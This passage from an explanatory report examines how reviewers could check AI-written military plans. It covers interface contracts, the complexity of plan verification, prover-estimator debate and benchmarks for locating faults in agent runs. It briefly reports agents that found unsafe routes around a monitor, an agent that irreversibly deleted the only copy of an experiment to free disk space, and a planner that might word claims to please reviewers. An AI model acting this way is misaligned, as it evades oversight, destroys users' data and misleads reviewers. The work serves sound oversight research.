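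A missing step is harder to find this way, because it does not appear in any pair. Software engineers can find some omissions, as well as conflicts, by dividing a system into segments and writing an *interface contract* for each. The contract states what the segment assumes about the others and what it guarantees to them. Planners could do the same. The bus segment might assume that the stadium has 150 people an hour ready to board, and guarantee delivery of 150 an hour to the terminal. The terminal segment might assume at most 200 arrivals an hour, and guarantee that all of them will leave the same day.

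The reviewer then checks that each segment can meet its guarantees if its assumptions hold, and that each assumption is guaranteed by another segment. Assumptions about the outside world, such as the weather, go on a separate list. If the bus segment's contract lists fuel for the return trip as an assumption, the second check would catch that the fuel is missing, because no other segment guarantees it.

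Contracts also reduce the number of comparisons. If planners divide the 60 steps into six segments of ten, each segment contains 45 pairs, which makes 270 in all. There are at most 15 connections between segments, so the reviewer makes at most 285 comparisons instead of 1,770.

That saving is safe only if the contracts mention every way the segments affect each other. If no contract mentions the terminal's diesel, steps 14, 31 and 44, each in a different segment, can together use it up while every contract looks sound. Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. The ferry segment might guarantee that the ferries will clear the pier once the hospital ship has docked, while the hospital ship segment guarantees that the ship will dock once the ferries have cleared the pier. Each segment's assumption matches the other's guarantee, but neither segment can begin.

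The contracts may also all rest on the same forecast, which a reviewer will see only by comparing their lists of outside assumptions. If the AI planner writes the contracts, it may leave out the same things it left out of the plan. Nobody seems to have published a trial of such contracts on military plans, so their value here is inferred from engineering.

### Is checking a plan easier than making one?

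Researchers in *automated planning*, the branch of computer science in which programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal, have studied how the work of checking a plan grows with its size. They treat a problem as easy if the work grows *polynomially*, for example with the square or cube of the plan's size, and as hard if every known method needs exponentially growing work in the worst case.

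A plan is easy to check when it lists its actions in a fixed order, the starting situation is known, and every action has known effects. In *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) describe how a program goes through the actions in order, confirms that each is possible in the situation the earlier ones have created, and checks whether the goal is met at the end. For a port plan of this kind, a computer could simulate the 60 steps almost instantly. It would also find the conflicts over tugs and diesel if its model included both resources.

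In a military plan, however, a higher headquarters sets a large task, and each level below breaks it into smaller ones. *Hierarchical task networks* (HTNs) formalize this process. The planner starts with one large task and uses a fixed list of permitted methods to replace it with smaller tasks until only actions remain. A checker must establish both that the actions are possible and that they are a permitted way of carrying out the original task.

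Behnke and colleagues proved that the extra requirement makes checking a plan *NP-complete*. A program can quickly confirm that such a plan is valid if it is given the right supporting details, but every known method of finding those details can take exponentially long.

Their proof uses the puzzle of deciding whether guards at a given number of junctions can watch every road in a network. Computer scientists already knew that this puzzle is NP-complete. Behnke and colleagues turned each road into a task that an action at either end could fulfill, and added tasks that use up all the actions at the unguarded junctions. To decide whether a finished list of actions is valid, the checker must work out which action serves which task, and doing so solves the puzzle. A port plan with hundreds of identical bus runs can be similarly hard to check if several combinations of runs could fulfill each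 task.

The result holds even for simple hierarchical plans with only two levels of breakdown and actions that have no preconditions or effects. It also holds if the checker already has a workable sequence of actions. Checking is still hard with a list of the methods the planner used, because the checker has to match the resulting tasks to those in the plan. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) proves that checking remains at least as hard as any NP-complete problem even when the tasks form separate chains, with a fixed order within each chain and none between them. The bus and airfield timetables could form two such chains.

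| Plan to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of actions, known start, known effects | Polynomial |
| Actions whose order is partly open, where the question is whether any order works | NP-complete |
| Sequence from a hierarchical plan in which every method fixes the full order of its tasks | P-complete, so still polynomial |
| Hierarchical plan in general | NP-complete |
| Plan that branches on what the person carrying it out knows, without loops | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
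| The same kind of plan with loops | EXPSPACE-complete |

The last two results come from Lang and Zanuttini (2012), whom Behnke and colleagues cite. Computer scientists believe Π₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. EXPSPACE-complete problems can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input.

Making a hierarchical plan is harder still. In general the problem is only *semi-decidable*, which means a program can find a plan if one exists but may search forever if none does. For one restricted class of hierarchical problems, *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) lists deciding whether a plan exists as PSPACE-complete, or EXPSPACE-complete if the tasks contain variables. So the theory supports the view that checking a plan is easier than making one. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI planner can skip the harder problem and submit a document that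 merely reads well, and the reviewer still has to do all the checking.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a program may check many real plans quickly. Reviewers can also make checking easier by asking the planner for the exact order of the actions, the methods it used, and a table matching each action to the task it serves. With all of these, a program can again check the plan in polynomial time.

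Those details are not enough if the plan has to work in situations nobody can predict. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts, such as whether the bridge will hold or the ferry crews will report, allow 1,048,576 starting situations. A computer can simulate any one of them quickly, and a single failure shows that the plan does not always work. But to show by simulation alone that the plan never fails, the computer might have to run every one.

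An enemy who reacts adds further possibilities. With three possible enemy moves at each of ten points, events can unfold in 59,049 ways, even if the plan specifies every reply. If the plan leaves the replies to the commander's judgment, the reviewer has to show that the commander will have a good reply to every enemy move, another to every enemy answer to that reply, and so on. In general, deciding who can win such a game with a limited number of turns is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists think PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

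A war plan resembles these hard cases much more than the easy one. It has layers, branches, unknown facts, actions whose order is partly open, and an enemy. No published theorem seems to cover all of these together. Some parts, such as a loading timetable with known capacities, can still be easy. A computer could simulate those while officers study the rest.

Even the easy parts need a formal model, and somebody has to translate the plan's prose into one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and checking the plans of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the language models' translations into a standard planning language kept the meaning of the original text. A simulator can check a mistranslated plan correctly, but its approval then doesn't apply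 to the original plan. It also can't detect that the ferry ramp is too weak if the formal model lists the ramp as strong enough.

Dantas and colleagues also report a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, in which a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single result from a narrow setting, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating. The agents could also change course while they acted, whereas the port plan is already finished when its reviewers read it.

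## Debate rules designed to defeat obfuscation

In the 2019 debates, an honest critic lost if it could not point to the flaw in its opponent's argument. Researchers have since tried to remove that disadvantage in two ways. Some rules require the argument's author to write it out so fully that a critic can find any flaw. Others let the critic win by giving honest probabilities, without naming a flaw.

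### Writing out the whole argument

The original theory of debate assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest debater can win with only a polynomial amount of computing, even if its opponent's computing power is unlimited. The human judge answers a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is.

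One example is a language model that drafts a contract. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so every passage has to be right, but experts cannot read every draft that a model produces in training. Under the new rules, one debater writes out all the reasoning behind the contract, a second debater looks for a wrong step, and a person judges only the disputed step. The second debater can find the wrong step because the first has made every step simple enough for a person to check, and because the second can predict the person's judgment.

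The whole argument has to exist in this form, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues name as a key limitation. In the port plan, the argument that the ferry ramp can carry loaded buses would have to include the ramp's design load, its last inspection, the weight of a full bus, and a reason to trust each figure. The 400 claims could turn into many thousands. The judge would see very few of them, but the AI critic would have to go through them all. For some claims, such as the claim that the ferry crews will report for duty, nobody could write an argument in this form.

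### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

*Prover-estimator debate* goes back to splitting a claim into parts and following only one of them. The *prover*, Alice, breaks the claim up, and the *estimator*, Bob, assigns each part a probability. In the corrected version of July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out the rules as follows:

1. Alice states her answer, for example that the ferry terminal can move 1,200 people a day. Bob gives the probability that the claim is true.
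2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into subclaims that she says settle it.
4. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, given how the earlier ones turned out.
5. A random draw that neither debater controls makes each subclaim true or false according to Bob's probabilities. A fixed rule then works out whether the original claim would be true in that case.
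6. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers.
7. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that.

In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the payoff depends on how far Bob's probability was from that verdict. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

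Suppose Bob gives the terminal claim a 60 percent probability and Alice says that is too low. She splits it into five subclaims that must all be true. If Bob treats the subclaims as independent and gives each one 90 percent, the probability that all five are true is 59 percent. That is close to his original figure, so Alice gains almost nothing on average. If he instead gives each one 99 percent, the combined probability is 95 percent, and Alice collects, on average, 35 percent of the reward available in that round.

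The available reward grows by a fixed factor each round, so if Bob misstates his probabilities at first and tells the truth later, he loses more when the inconsistency comes out than he gained before.

In the 2018 version, the critic chose which part of the argument to pursue, so he had to know where the flaw was. In this version Alice chooses, so she needs to know where Bob's probabilities are wrong.

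### Why the estimator wins when nobody can find the flaw

Suppose Alice defends a bad plan with 20 subclaims. One of them is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each a 95 percent chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 95 is too low. In 19 cases out of 20 the subclaim is true and she gains 5 points, but in the other it is false and she loses 95. The gains also total 95, so on average she earns nothing. She could do better only if she knew something about where the flaw was.

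If Alice splits the chosen subclaim into 20 again, each part is one of the plan's 400 claims. Bob's probability for a true claim is then off by about a quarter of a percentage point, so Alice has even less to win.

Bob can also maintain that the plan as a whole is bad. He gives the first subclaim a 19 in 20 chance of being true. If it is true, he gives the second an 18 in 19 chance, and so on. If the first 19 are all true, the last must be false, so he gives it no chance. These probabilities make each subclaim 95 percent likely on its own, but the chance that all 20 are true is zero. The logistics officer who is sure that the evacuation will take longer than five days, but can't say which claim is wrong, could take this position under these rules.

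In real arguments, Bob will rarely know the true odds exactly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he only needs probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the true ones, on average over many questions. They show that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than Alice can produce these probabilities. Their proof starts with an estimator that treats all answers as equally likely and corrects it each time Alice's strategy could exploit a pattern in its errors, which takes only a limited number of corrections.

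However, nobody could build an estimator this way, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a good Bob exists, so developers would have to find him by training. The proof's upper bound on the computing he needs also grows at least fourfold with every subclaim added to a round. Five subclaims multiply it by about 1,000 and 20 by about a trillion, so in general Alice has to split her argument into a few parts at a time.

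### What the theorems promise

The guarantees depend on how errors in the parts affect the whole. Let pᵢ be the correct probability of subclaim *i* and qᵢ the one Bob gives, and let ε be the most by which any qᵢ is wrong. *Stability* means that the resulting error in the main claim is at most ρ times as large:

if |pᵢ − qᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*, then |P(claim is true, using p) − P(claim is true, using q)| ≤ ρε

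A small ρ means that the conclusion's probability barely changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Researchers who combine many studies do a similar check by dropping one study at a time to see whether the overall result changes.

*Completeness* is the promise to an honest prover. Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument. If *d* is the number of rounds of splitting and V is her total payoff, then on all but a small share of questions she can secure

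E[V] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does. Here E[V] is her average payoff over the random draws.

*Soundness* is the promise that lying does not pay. For every strategy Alice might use, there is an estimator of limited size that holds her average payoff over all questions to

E[V] < P(Alice's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small amount that shrinks as Bob uses more computing. An Alice who always answers wrongly earns almost nothing.

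Soundness does not require stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, she may lose even when her conclusion is true, but she can't expect to gain by arguing for a false one. Both guarantees concern payoffs, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. That definition limited the errors in Bob's *conditional* probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given how the earlier ones turned out. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the paper later, found the mistake and fixed it by instead limiting the errors in *marginal* probabilities, meaning the overall probability of each subclaim.

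Suppose, for example, that the plan needs any three of five supply routes into the port, and that all five will in fact stay open. Bob says that each has a 10 percent chance of closing. Under the conditional definition, that figure must hold whatever happens to the other routes, so the chance that three or more close is below 1 percent. If only the overall figure for each route must be 10 percent, Bob can say that one event would close all five, and the chance of failure rises to 10 percent. The conditional definition excluded this possibility, so it made arguments look sturdier than they were.

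The paper's main text still gives the uncorrected, conditional definition and sets ρ at one half. Under the marginal definition, ρ is at least 1 for any argument that errors could overturn, because Bob can always say that those errors would happen together. The formulas above therefore follow the proofs in the appendix.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler set of rules whose guarantees hold in the worst case instead of on average. The rules cover the same class of stable problems, so they still exclude fragile arguments.

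### How much the result should change

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the June 2025 post that introduced the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that the work does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes, who led the 2020 work on obfuscation, praised the mathematics in a comment but wrote that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading.

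Her reason was that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated will never be fooled by one. The hard part is accepting large, honest arguments that look just like the dishonest ones. She did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

Irving replied "I agree with this!" and said he and his colleagues hoped to run more experiments with people and build test questions that might bring out obfuscation. He thought later experiments had been too weak to detect it. Jacob Pfau, who has written about debate with Irving, was less ready to agree. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realized that these arguments need only threaten completeness, and should change their views significantly.

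Barnes's objection matters more for military plans than Pfau's point about soundness. A staff can already protect itself from hidden errors by refusing every long plan, but it also needs a way to approve good plans, and the protocol provides one only when those plans are stable. Pfau is still right that soundness matters. Before this work, it was not clear that a critic with similar computing power could keep a dishonest debater from gaining an advantage without discarding every suspicious argument.

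Barnes saw two other ways debate might still work. Obfuscated arguments may be rare, either because they are hard to build or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. Or researchers may find rules for identifying when debaters know a subject well enough that they would notice which branch contained a flaw, as mathematicians would with the short primality proof.

### A first test with trained models

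The theorems apply to debaters who already play well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train such debaters and described their work as the first complete test of the protocol. There seem to be no other published tests as of December 2026.

The researchers trained two copies of a small, one-billion-parameter language model to debate answers to questions about long passages of text. Larger models stood in for the human judge. After each batch of debates, they adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judges' verdicts. They adjusted the prover only after every fifth batch, because the theory assumes that the estimator has time to adapt to the prover.

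Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much in 100 batches. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50 percent.

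Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn, and they say that scale alone does not explain it. Their experiment cannot establish that, since even their largest model was small by 2026 standards. They list model size among the experiment's limitations and say that the results don't refute the theory. The test included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it provides no evidence about obfuscation. It does show that good rules are not enough to produce a Bob who gives sensible probabilities. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) addresses the mismatch theoretically and argues that research on overseeing powerful AI should center on learning.

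### What stability means for the port plan

Suppose one part of the evacuation depends on five links, all of which must work: registration at the stadium, the buses, the bridge, the ferry ramp and the ferries. Supplies for the port arrive by five routes, and any three are enough. Assume that the links and routes succeed or fail independently.

| | Each part succeeds 90% of the time | Each part succeeds 80% of the time |
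|---|---|---|
| Five links, all needed | 59% | 33% |
| Five routes, any three needed | 99% | 94% |

If the planner has overrated every part by ten points, the chain of links loses 26 points but the supply plan loses only 5, so a commander who doesn't fully trust the planner's figures can still rely on the supply plan.

This illustrates stability, but the formal definition measures errors from the true answers and allows parts to fail together in any pattern. Suppose all five parts will work, but Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of failing, for a total of 50 percentage points. One failed link breaks the chain, so he can give the chain up to a 50 percent chance of failing, and ρ is 5. The supply plan fails only if three routes close together, so the same 50 points give it at most about a 17 percent chance of failing, and ρ is 5/3.

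The difference grows with each level of splitting. With three rounds, completeness guarantees an honest prover at least 1/625 for arguments built like the chain and about 1/8 for those built like the supply plan. Barnes made a related point when she read the 2025 definition as ruling out any argument in which errors can add up, such as one that needs every step to be correct.

If Alice and Bob can't locate the errors in a plan, the commander should prefer a plan that would survive a few errors wherever they are. Rules that reward this stability push an AI planner toward such plans, because it scores higher by finding a second ramp than by arguing better for the first. This tolerance for errors also makes random checks more informative.

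A plan can also appear to have margin that it lacks, as with the two piers that depend on the same tugs. Suppose the planner adds a backup for each of the five links, and every link and backup works 90 percent of the time. If they are all independent, the chain's chance of success rises from 59 to 95 percent. But if each backup fails whenever the original does, the chance stays at 59 percent. Bob can claim that the backups would fail this way, so ρ is still 5. The supply plan can also lose its margin, because once two routes have closed, all three that remain are essential.

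Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that enough independent evidence for every judgment can make an argument stable, but they warn that a judge cannot confirm independence by examining each piece of evidence, because someone has to know how the pieces are connected. At the port, an engineer might notice that all five supply routes cross the same bridge, which would make the supply plan no more reliable than the bridge.

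The protocol also assumes a fixed rule for deciding whether the main claim is true once the truth of its parts is known. A mathematical proof has such a rule, but a staff would have to write one for the evacuation. If the staff forgot that the buses need fuel to return from the terminal, the plan would fail even if Bob gave perfect probabilities for every listed part.

### When a commander could accept the price

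A commander who insists on a safety margin will reject some fragile plans that would have worked. This does little harm in peacetime, when the staff has months to ask for another version, or at any time when the spare ships and buses would otherwise be idle.

Suppose the lean plan for the port moves all 9,000 people if its five links hold and 4,500 if any fails. A sturdier plan has an independent backup for each link, but it holds back vehicles that could otherwise evacuate people, so it moves only 8,000 if it succeeds and 4,000 if it fails.

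| Chance that each link or backup works | People moved on average, lean plan | People moved on average, sturdier plan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7,160 | 7,800 |
| 95% | 7,980 | 7,950 |
| 98% | 8,570 | 7,990 |

The two plans are about equal when each link is 95 percent reliable. Below that, the sturdier plan's margin saves more people than it leaves behind. A commander who can't tell whether the links are 90 or 98 percent reliable has some reason to choose the sturdier plan, because wrongly choosing it saves about 580 fewer people on average, while wrongly choosing the lean plan saves about 640 fewer. But the difference is small, and a slightly larger reserve would reverse it.

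Sometimes every possible plan is fragile. If the port has one ramp and the hostile army is a day away, a rule that rejects every fragile plan leaves the commander with none. The staff could then use the stability check to warn the commander which parts of the plan have no backup, instead of using it to reject the plan. The commander could then send the engineers to the ramp first.

### Who would supply the probabilities

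The protocol's guarantee requires an estimator that knows roughly what the prover knows. In the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving explained that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones. A much stronger prover can steer the argument in ways that the estimator cannot answer. The theorem therefore does not protect staff officers who assign probabilities to the claims of a more capable AI planner.

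A second copy of the planner would meet that condition, but it would probably make the same mistakes. If both copies misread the port survey, both will rate the ramp as safe, and only inspecting the ramp can correct the error. The officers may have information that neither copy has, such as last year's strike by the ferry crews. But they should estimate only the probability of each link and leave the multiplication to a computer. Past operations can provide figures for routine tasks such as bus runs, but not for how these crews will behave as a hostile army approaches.

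The wording of the plan can also distort the estimates. A reader of the post, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if human judges consistently rated positive-sounding claims as more likely. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could exploit this. Irving called systematic human error a big issue and did not claim that the protocol solves it. An AI planner that has learned what reviewers like may write "experienced local crews will operate the ferries" instead of "the crews will come to work under shellfire". The first sounds more likely, even though both describe the same event.

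The payoff depends on a judge who can settle the last claim. In training, developers could use exercises or past operations with known outcomes. For the evacuation itself, nobody can know in advance whether the crews will report, so a reviewer who gives their arrival a 20 percent chance faces no penalty for being too pessimistic. A staff could reduce that problem by recording its reviewers' estimates in exercises and scoring them afterward. It would then at least know which reviewers' 90 percent predictions come true about 90 percent of the time.

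## Experiments on finding the fault in a long chain of steps

Under the prover-estimator rules, Bob can win without naming the flaw in Alice's argument, but a commander who wants to repair the port plan needs to know which step to change. *Fault localization* means identifying the step where a plan or a run goes wrong, rather than only judging that it fails. No published experiment seems to have measured it on military plans, but researchers have measured it on the work of AI agents.

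### Finding the first mistake in an agent's run

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which AI agents attempted a long task. The agents repaired software in 565 runs, worked through a computer's command line in 1,851, and analyzed biological data in 102. The record of each step contains the agent's written reasoning, its action, and what the computer returned. Software runs averaged 28 steps, command-line runs 33, and biology runs 10. The longest run had 200 steps, so the port plan's 60 steps fall within the range.

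Two annotators read each run separately and looked for the first mistake. A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to a decision, the decision was wrong given the evidence the agent had then, and it left the agent on a path that could not solve the task. The annotators cannot have applied the last condition strictly, because 343 runs with a marked mistake still solved the task. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.77 out of 1 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. A third annotator settled most of the disagreements, and the researchers discarded the few runs still in dispute. For the science runs, annotators also saw the correct answer and some suggestions from AI judges, which nobody reviewing a plan would have.

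The researchers used these runs to build TRAVERSE, a test of 1,423 runs, 885 of which contain a marked mistake. Six large language models acted as judges. Each read the whole record of a run and gave the number of the first wrong step, or reported that there was none.

| Judge | Software: exact step | Software: within 3 steps | Command line: exact step | Command line: within 3 steps | Science: exact step |
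|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 49% | 32% | 54% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 46% | 30% | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 31% | 32% | 54% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19% | 32% | 23% | 40% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 31% | 28% | 47% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 17% | 25% | 42% | 39% |

On the two kinds of long run, the best result was 32.3 percent. The best judges came within three steps of the mistake in only about half of the runs. An answer that close would still be useful, because it narrows 60 steps to seven, but a reviewer would not know which answers were close. The newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, may do better, but Rahman and colleagues did not test them.

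Longer runs seem harder, but the evidence is mixed. The best score fell from 63 percent on the short science runs to 27 percent on the software runs, but those runs also differ in subject, and even a blind guess is more likely to be right on a short run. Among runs with a mistake, the command-line ones were longer on average than the software ones, yet most judges did better on them. Rahman and colleagues say that errors also grow with length within each subject, but give no figures.

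They also conclude that judging whether a run went wrong is much easier than finding where. They measure this with F1, which combines the share of flagged runs that contained a mistake with the share of runs containing a mistake that the judge flagged. The best scores were 69.9 on software and 88.2 on the command line. These are only slightly higher than the 67.5 and 85.7 or so that a judge would score by flagging every run without reading it, because 306 of the 600 software runs and 541 of the 721 command-line runs contained a mistake. On the software runs, only GPT-5.5 did better than flagging everything. Its verdict was right for about 64 percent of those runs, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

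The judges also made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 caught 82 percent of the software runs that contained a mistake, but about two in five of its alarms were false, so a staff that used it as a reviewer would spend much of its time checking them. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32 percent, so a staff that relied on it would approve most of the faulty runs.

### Failed runs in which no step was wrong

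For plan review, the most important runs are ones that this localization test left out. In 588 runs the agent failed its task although the annotators had marked no step as wrong. These make up about 43 percent of all failures. The researchers found this group by comparing two records: whether the run had passed the task's final check, and whether the annotators had marked a first mistake. The published counts give the full comparison:

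| | Solved the task | Failed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No step marked wrong | 808 | 588 |
| At least one step marked wrong | 343 | 779 |

If a reviewer had approved every run whose steps all passed, 42 percent of the 1,396 approved runs would have failed. That is only 12 percentage points lower than the 54 percent failure rate among all runs.

How well a clean review predicts success depends on the kind of task. In software, annotators found no wrong step in 56 percent of the successful runs and 50 percent of the failed ones, so a clean review was almost no help in predicting the outcome. On the command line, the figures were 77 and 43 percent. In science they were 96 and 28 percent, which makes a clean review fairly good evidence of success, though there were few science runs. The software figures are close partly because agents often made a mistake and then fixed it, so many successful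 runs contain a wrong step.

Rahman and colleagues describe these 588 failures as building up gradually over several weak decisions. That may be true of many, but the labels show only that no single step met the definition of a mistake. All three of the ways in which the port plan can fail could produce such a run:

- The planner relies on a port survey that gives the wrong strength for the ferry ramp. Relying on it was reasonable on the evidence, so an annotator would mark the step correct, although the claim is false.
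- Each of the 60 steps is a sensible risk, and one of them goes badly.
- Nobody planned fuel for the buses' return trip, and a missing step cannot be marked wrong.

Some of the 588 may have nothing wrong with them. A badly written final check can fail good work, and another team found mismatches between the written tasks and their tests in a different coding benchmark. Annotators will also have missed some mistakes. The 43 percent is therefore a rough figure for failures that step-by-step review did not explain, and nobody has sorted these failures by cause.

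This group also makes the judges' scores harder to interpret, because TRAVERSE counts a run as correct if it has no marked mistake, whether or not the agent completed its task. In the science set, about 14 of the 64 "correct" runs appear to have failed. A judge that flagged one of these runs because it failed would lose points, so the test doesn't really measure how well a judge assesses a run as a whole.

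In about 84 percent of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step looked correct on its own. In 38.5 percent of the runs with a marked mistake, the agent never acknowledged the mistake in its later reasoning. When an agent did notice, it was usually because the computer had returned an error message.

In a separate safety check, an AI judge flagged 65 unsafe actions across the runs, three quarters of them irreversible. Annotators had marked 54 percent of the 65 as correct steps. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then completed its task, and the run counted as solved. Clearing space was a reasonable way to keep going, and only someone who knew what else depended on that directory could see the harm. A second AI judge disagreed about how common unsafe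 actions were, so their number is uncertain.

### A small model that learned to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout, a small model they trained to label every step of a run as correct or incorrect, located first mistakes better than the large judges did on 258 runs it had not seen. The large judges' low scores therefore don't mean the task is impossible. Scout has four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is far fewer than the other judges have. They also report that the skill carried over to the science runs, although Scout's training included none.

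The researchers designed the reward to discourage the model from approving every step, which human reviewers are also tempted to do. A model that did so would be right about 91 percent of the time, because that share of the steps in the runs prepared for training was correct. Averaging its accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect steps would still give it a score of 50 percent. The researchers therefore multiplied the two, so that a model that approved every step of a faulty run would score zero because it caught none of the mistakes. This product made up 70 percent of the reward, and the other 30 percent depended on whether the model's verdict on the whole run was right.

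Scout then chose among several attempts at the same task. On 89 command-line tasks, its choices succeeded 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 81.8 percent for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and 84.3 percent when Gemini 3.1 Pro did the choosing. The gain was much smaller on 500 software tasks, where Scout reached 78.0 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 77.4 percent, a difference of about three tasks.

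This is the best evidence against the view that nobody can find the fault in a long chain of steps. It suggests that the large models lacked practice at this task more than ability. An AI planner can write ten evacuation plans as easily as one, and the result also suggests that a trained reviewer could pick the best.

Scout's results call for caution for two reasons. First, Scout learned from people's labels on 1,904 finished runs, and no comparable collection of labeled military plans seems to exist. Second, the researchers took those runs from a larger set that included failed runs in which annotators had marked no step wrong, and the training rewarded Scout for approving every step of any such run. Scout may therefore have learned to overlook the failures that step-by-step review misses. Its success at choosing between attempts shows that it detects some signs of overall failure, but the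 researchers do not report how it did on failed runs with no step marked wrong.

Earlier tests of step-level error finding resemble plan review less closely. In the researchers' comparison, ProcessBench and PRMBench cover single pieces of reasoning instead of agents at work. ToolPRMBench and Web-Shepherd do cover agents, but they have runs of up to about 30 and 40 steps, respectively, and do not use naturally occurring errors. Other tests grade whole runs without identifying where they went wrong.

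### Plans that meet most requirements and still fail

The agents in TRAVERSE acted as they went along. *DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a staff's work, because the language model has to deliver a finished plan. The benchmark, from January 2026, includes 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and in English. The model searches a database of trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes a multi-day itinerary, timed to the minute and with a full budget. It finds some obstacles only if it looks for them, such as a museum that is closed on the planned day or a flight with too few seats left.

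A program then tests each itinerary on eight practical aspects, such as opening hours, travel times and correct costs, and checks whether it meets every wish the traveler expressed. The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 88.5 percent of the practical aspects on average and met all the traveler's wishes in 83.3 percent of tasks, but only 35.0 percent of its itineraries passed every test. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 79.3 and 70.9 percent on the two measures, and 22.7 percent of its itineraries passed every test. Later models may do much better.

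Zhang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine individually correct actions into a plan that works as a whole. Their results fit a simpler explanation about as well, which is that the risk of failure accumulates across requirements. If the eight practical aspects and the traveler's wishes were independent, the chance of passing all of them would be at most 0.885 to the 8th power times 0.833, or about 31 percent. GPT-5.2 did slightly better than that. Claude 4.5 Opus did about twice as well as the same calculation predicts, because its failures tended to fall on the same plans. So the gap between 88 and 35 percent is about what one would expect when a plan must meet nine requirements. The plans are still inadequate, because meeting the other requirements doesn't help a traveler who misses a train. But the benchmark is good evidence of accumulated risk and weaker evidence that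 models have a special weakness in coordinating steps.

The researchers' error analysis gives some direct evidence of such a weakness. Even the best models left out searches they needed, noticed unstated obstacles less often than stated wishes, and seldom repaired a plan after a later choice broke an earlier one.

More steps make this worse. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lengthened tasks in a controlled way, by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs. In all four areas tested, agents coped with slightly longer tasks and then failed abruptly beyond a certain length. The models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, are old by now, and newer ones would presumably cope with longer tasks. An AI judge also sorted failures into seven types, such as planning errors and forgotten instructions. On 40 failed runs, its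 agreement with a human expert was 0.84, compared with 0.61 between two human experts. That is encouraging, but a reviewer who knows that an evacuation failed because of a planning error still doesn't know which of the 60 steps to change.

Scores for separate steps are also hard to trust for a mathematical reason. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, consider a planner that always takes the step with the best immediate score. They prove that if the score ever ranks one action above another, there is a possible situation in which following it earns nothing while another route earns an arbitrarily large reward. At the port, the best-looking first move might be to use both tugs for the hospital ship, because it carries the most people. If the ferries then miss the only high tide that day, no later step can make up for it. The proof concerns the worst case, and the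 accompanying experiments used a small, old model to answer questions. But a reviewer who scores each step by how good it looks on its own uses the same kind of information as that planner, and would approve the same first move. Looking even one step ahead removes the problem in some of these situations.

### Debate experiments in 2025 and 2026

The debaters in the 2020 work were people. Newer experiments use language models instead and measure the judges' accuracy on a larger scale.

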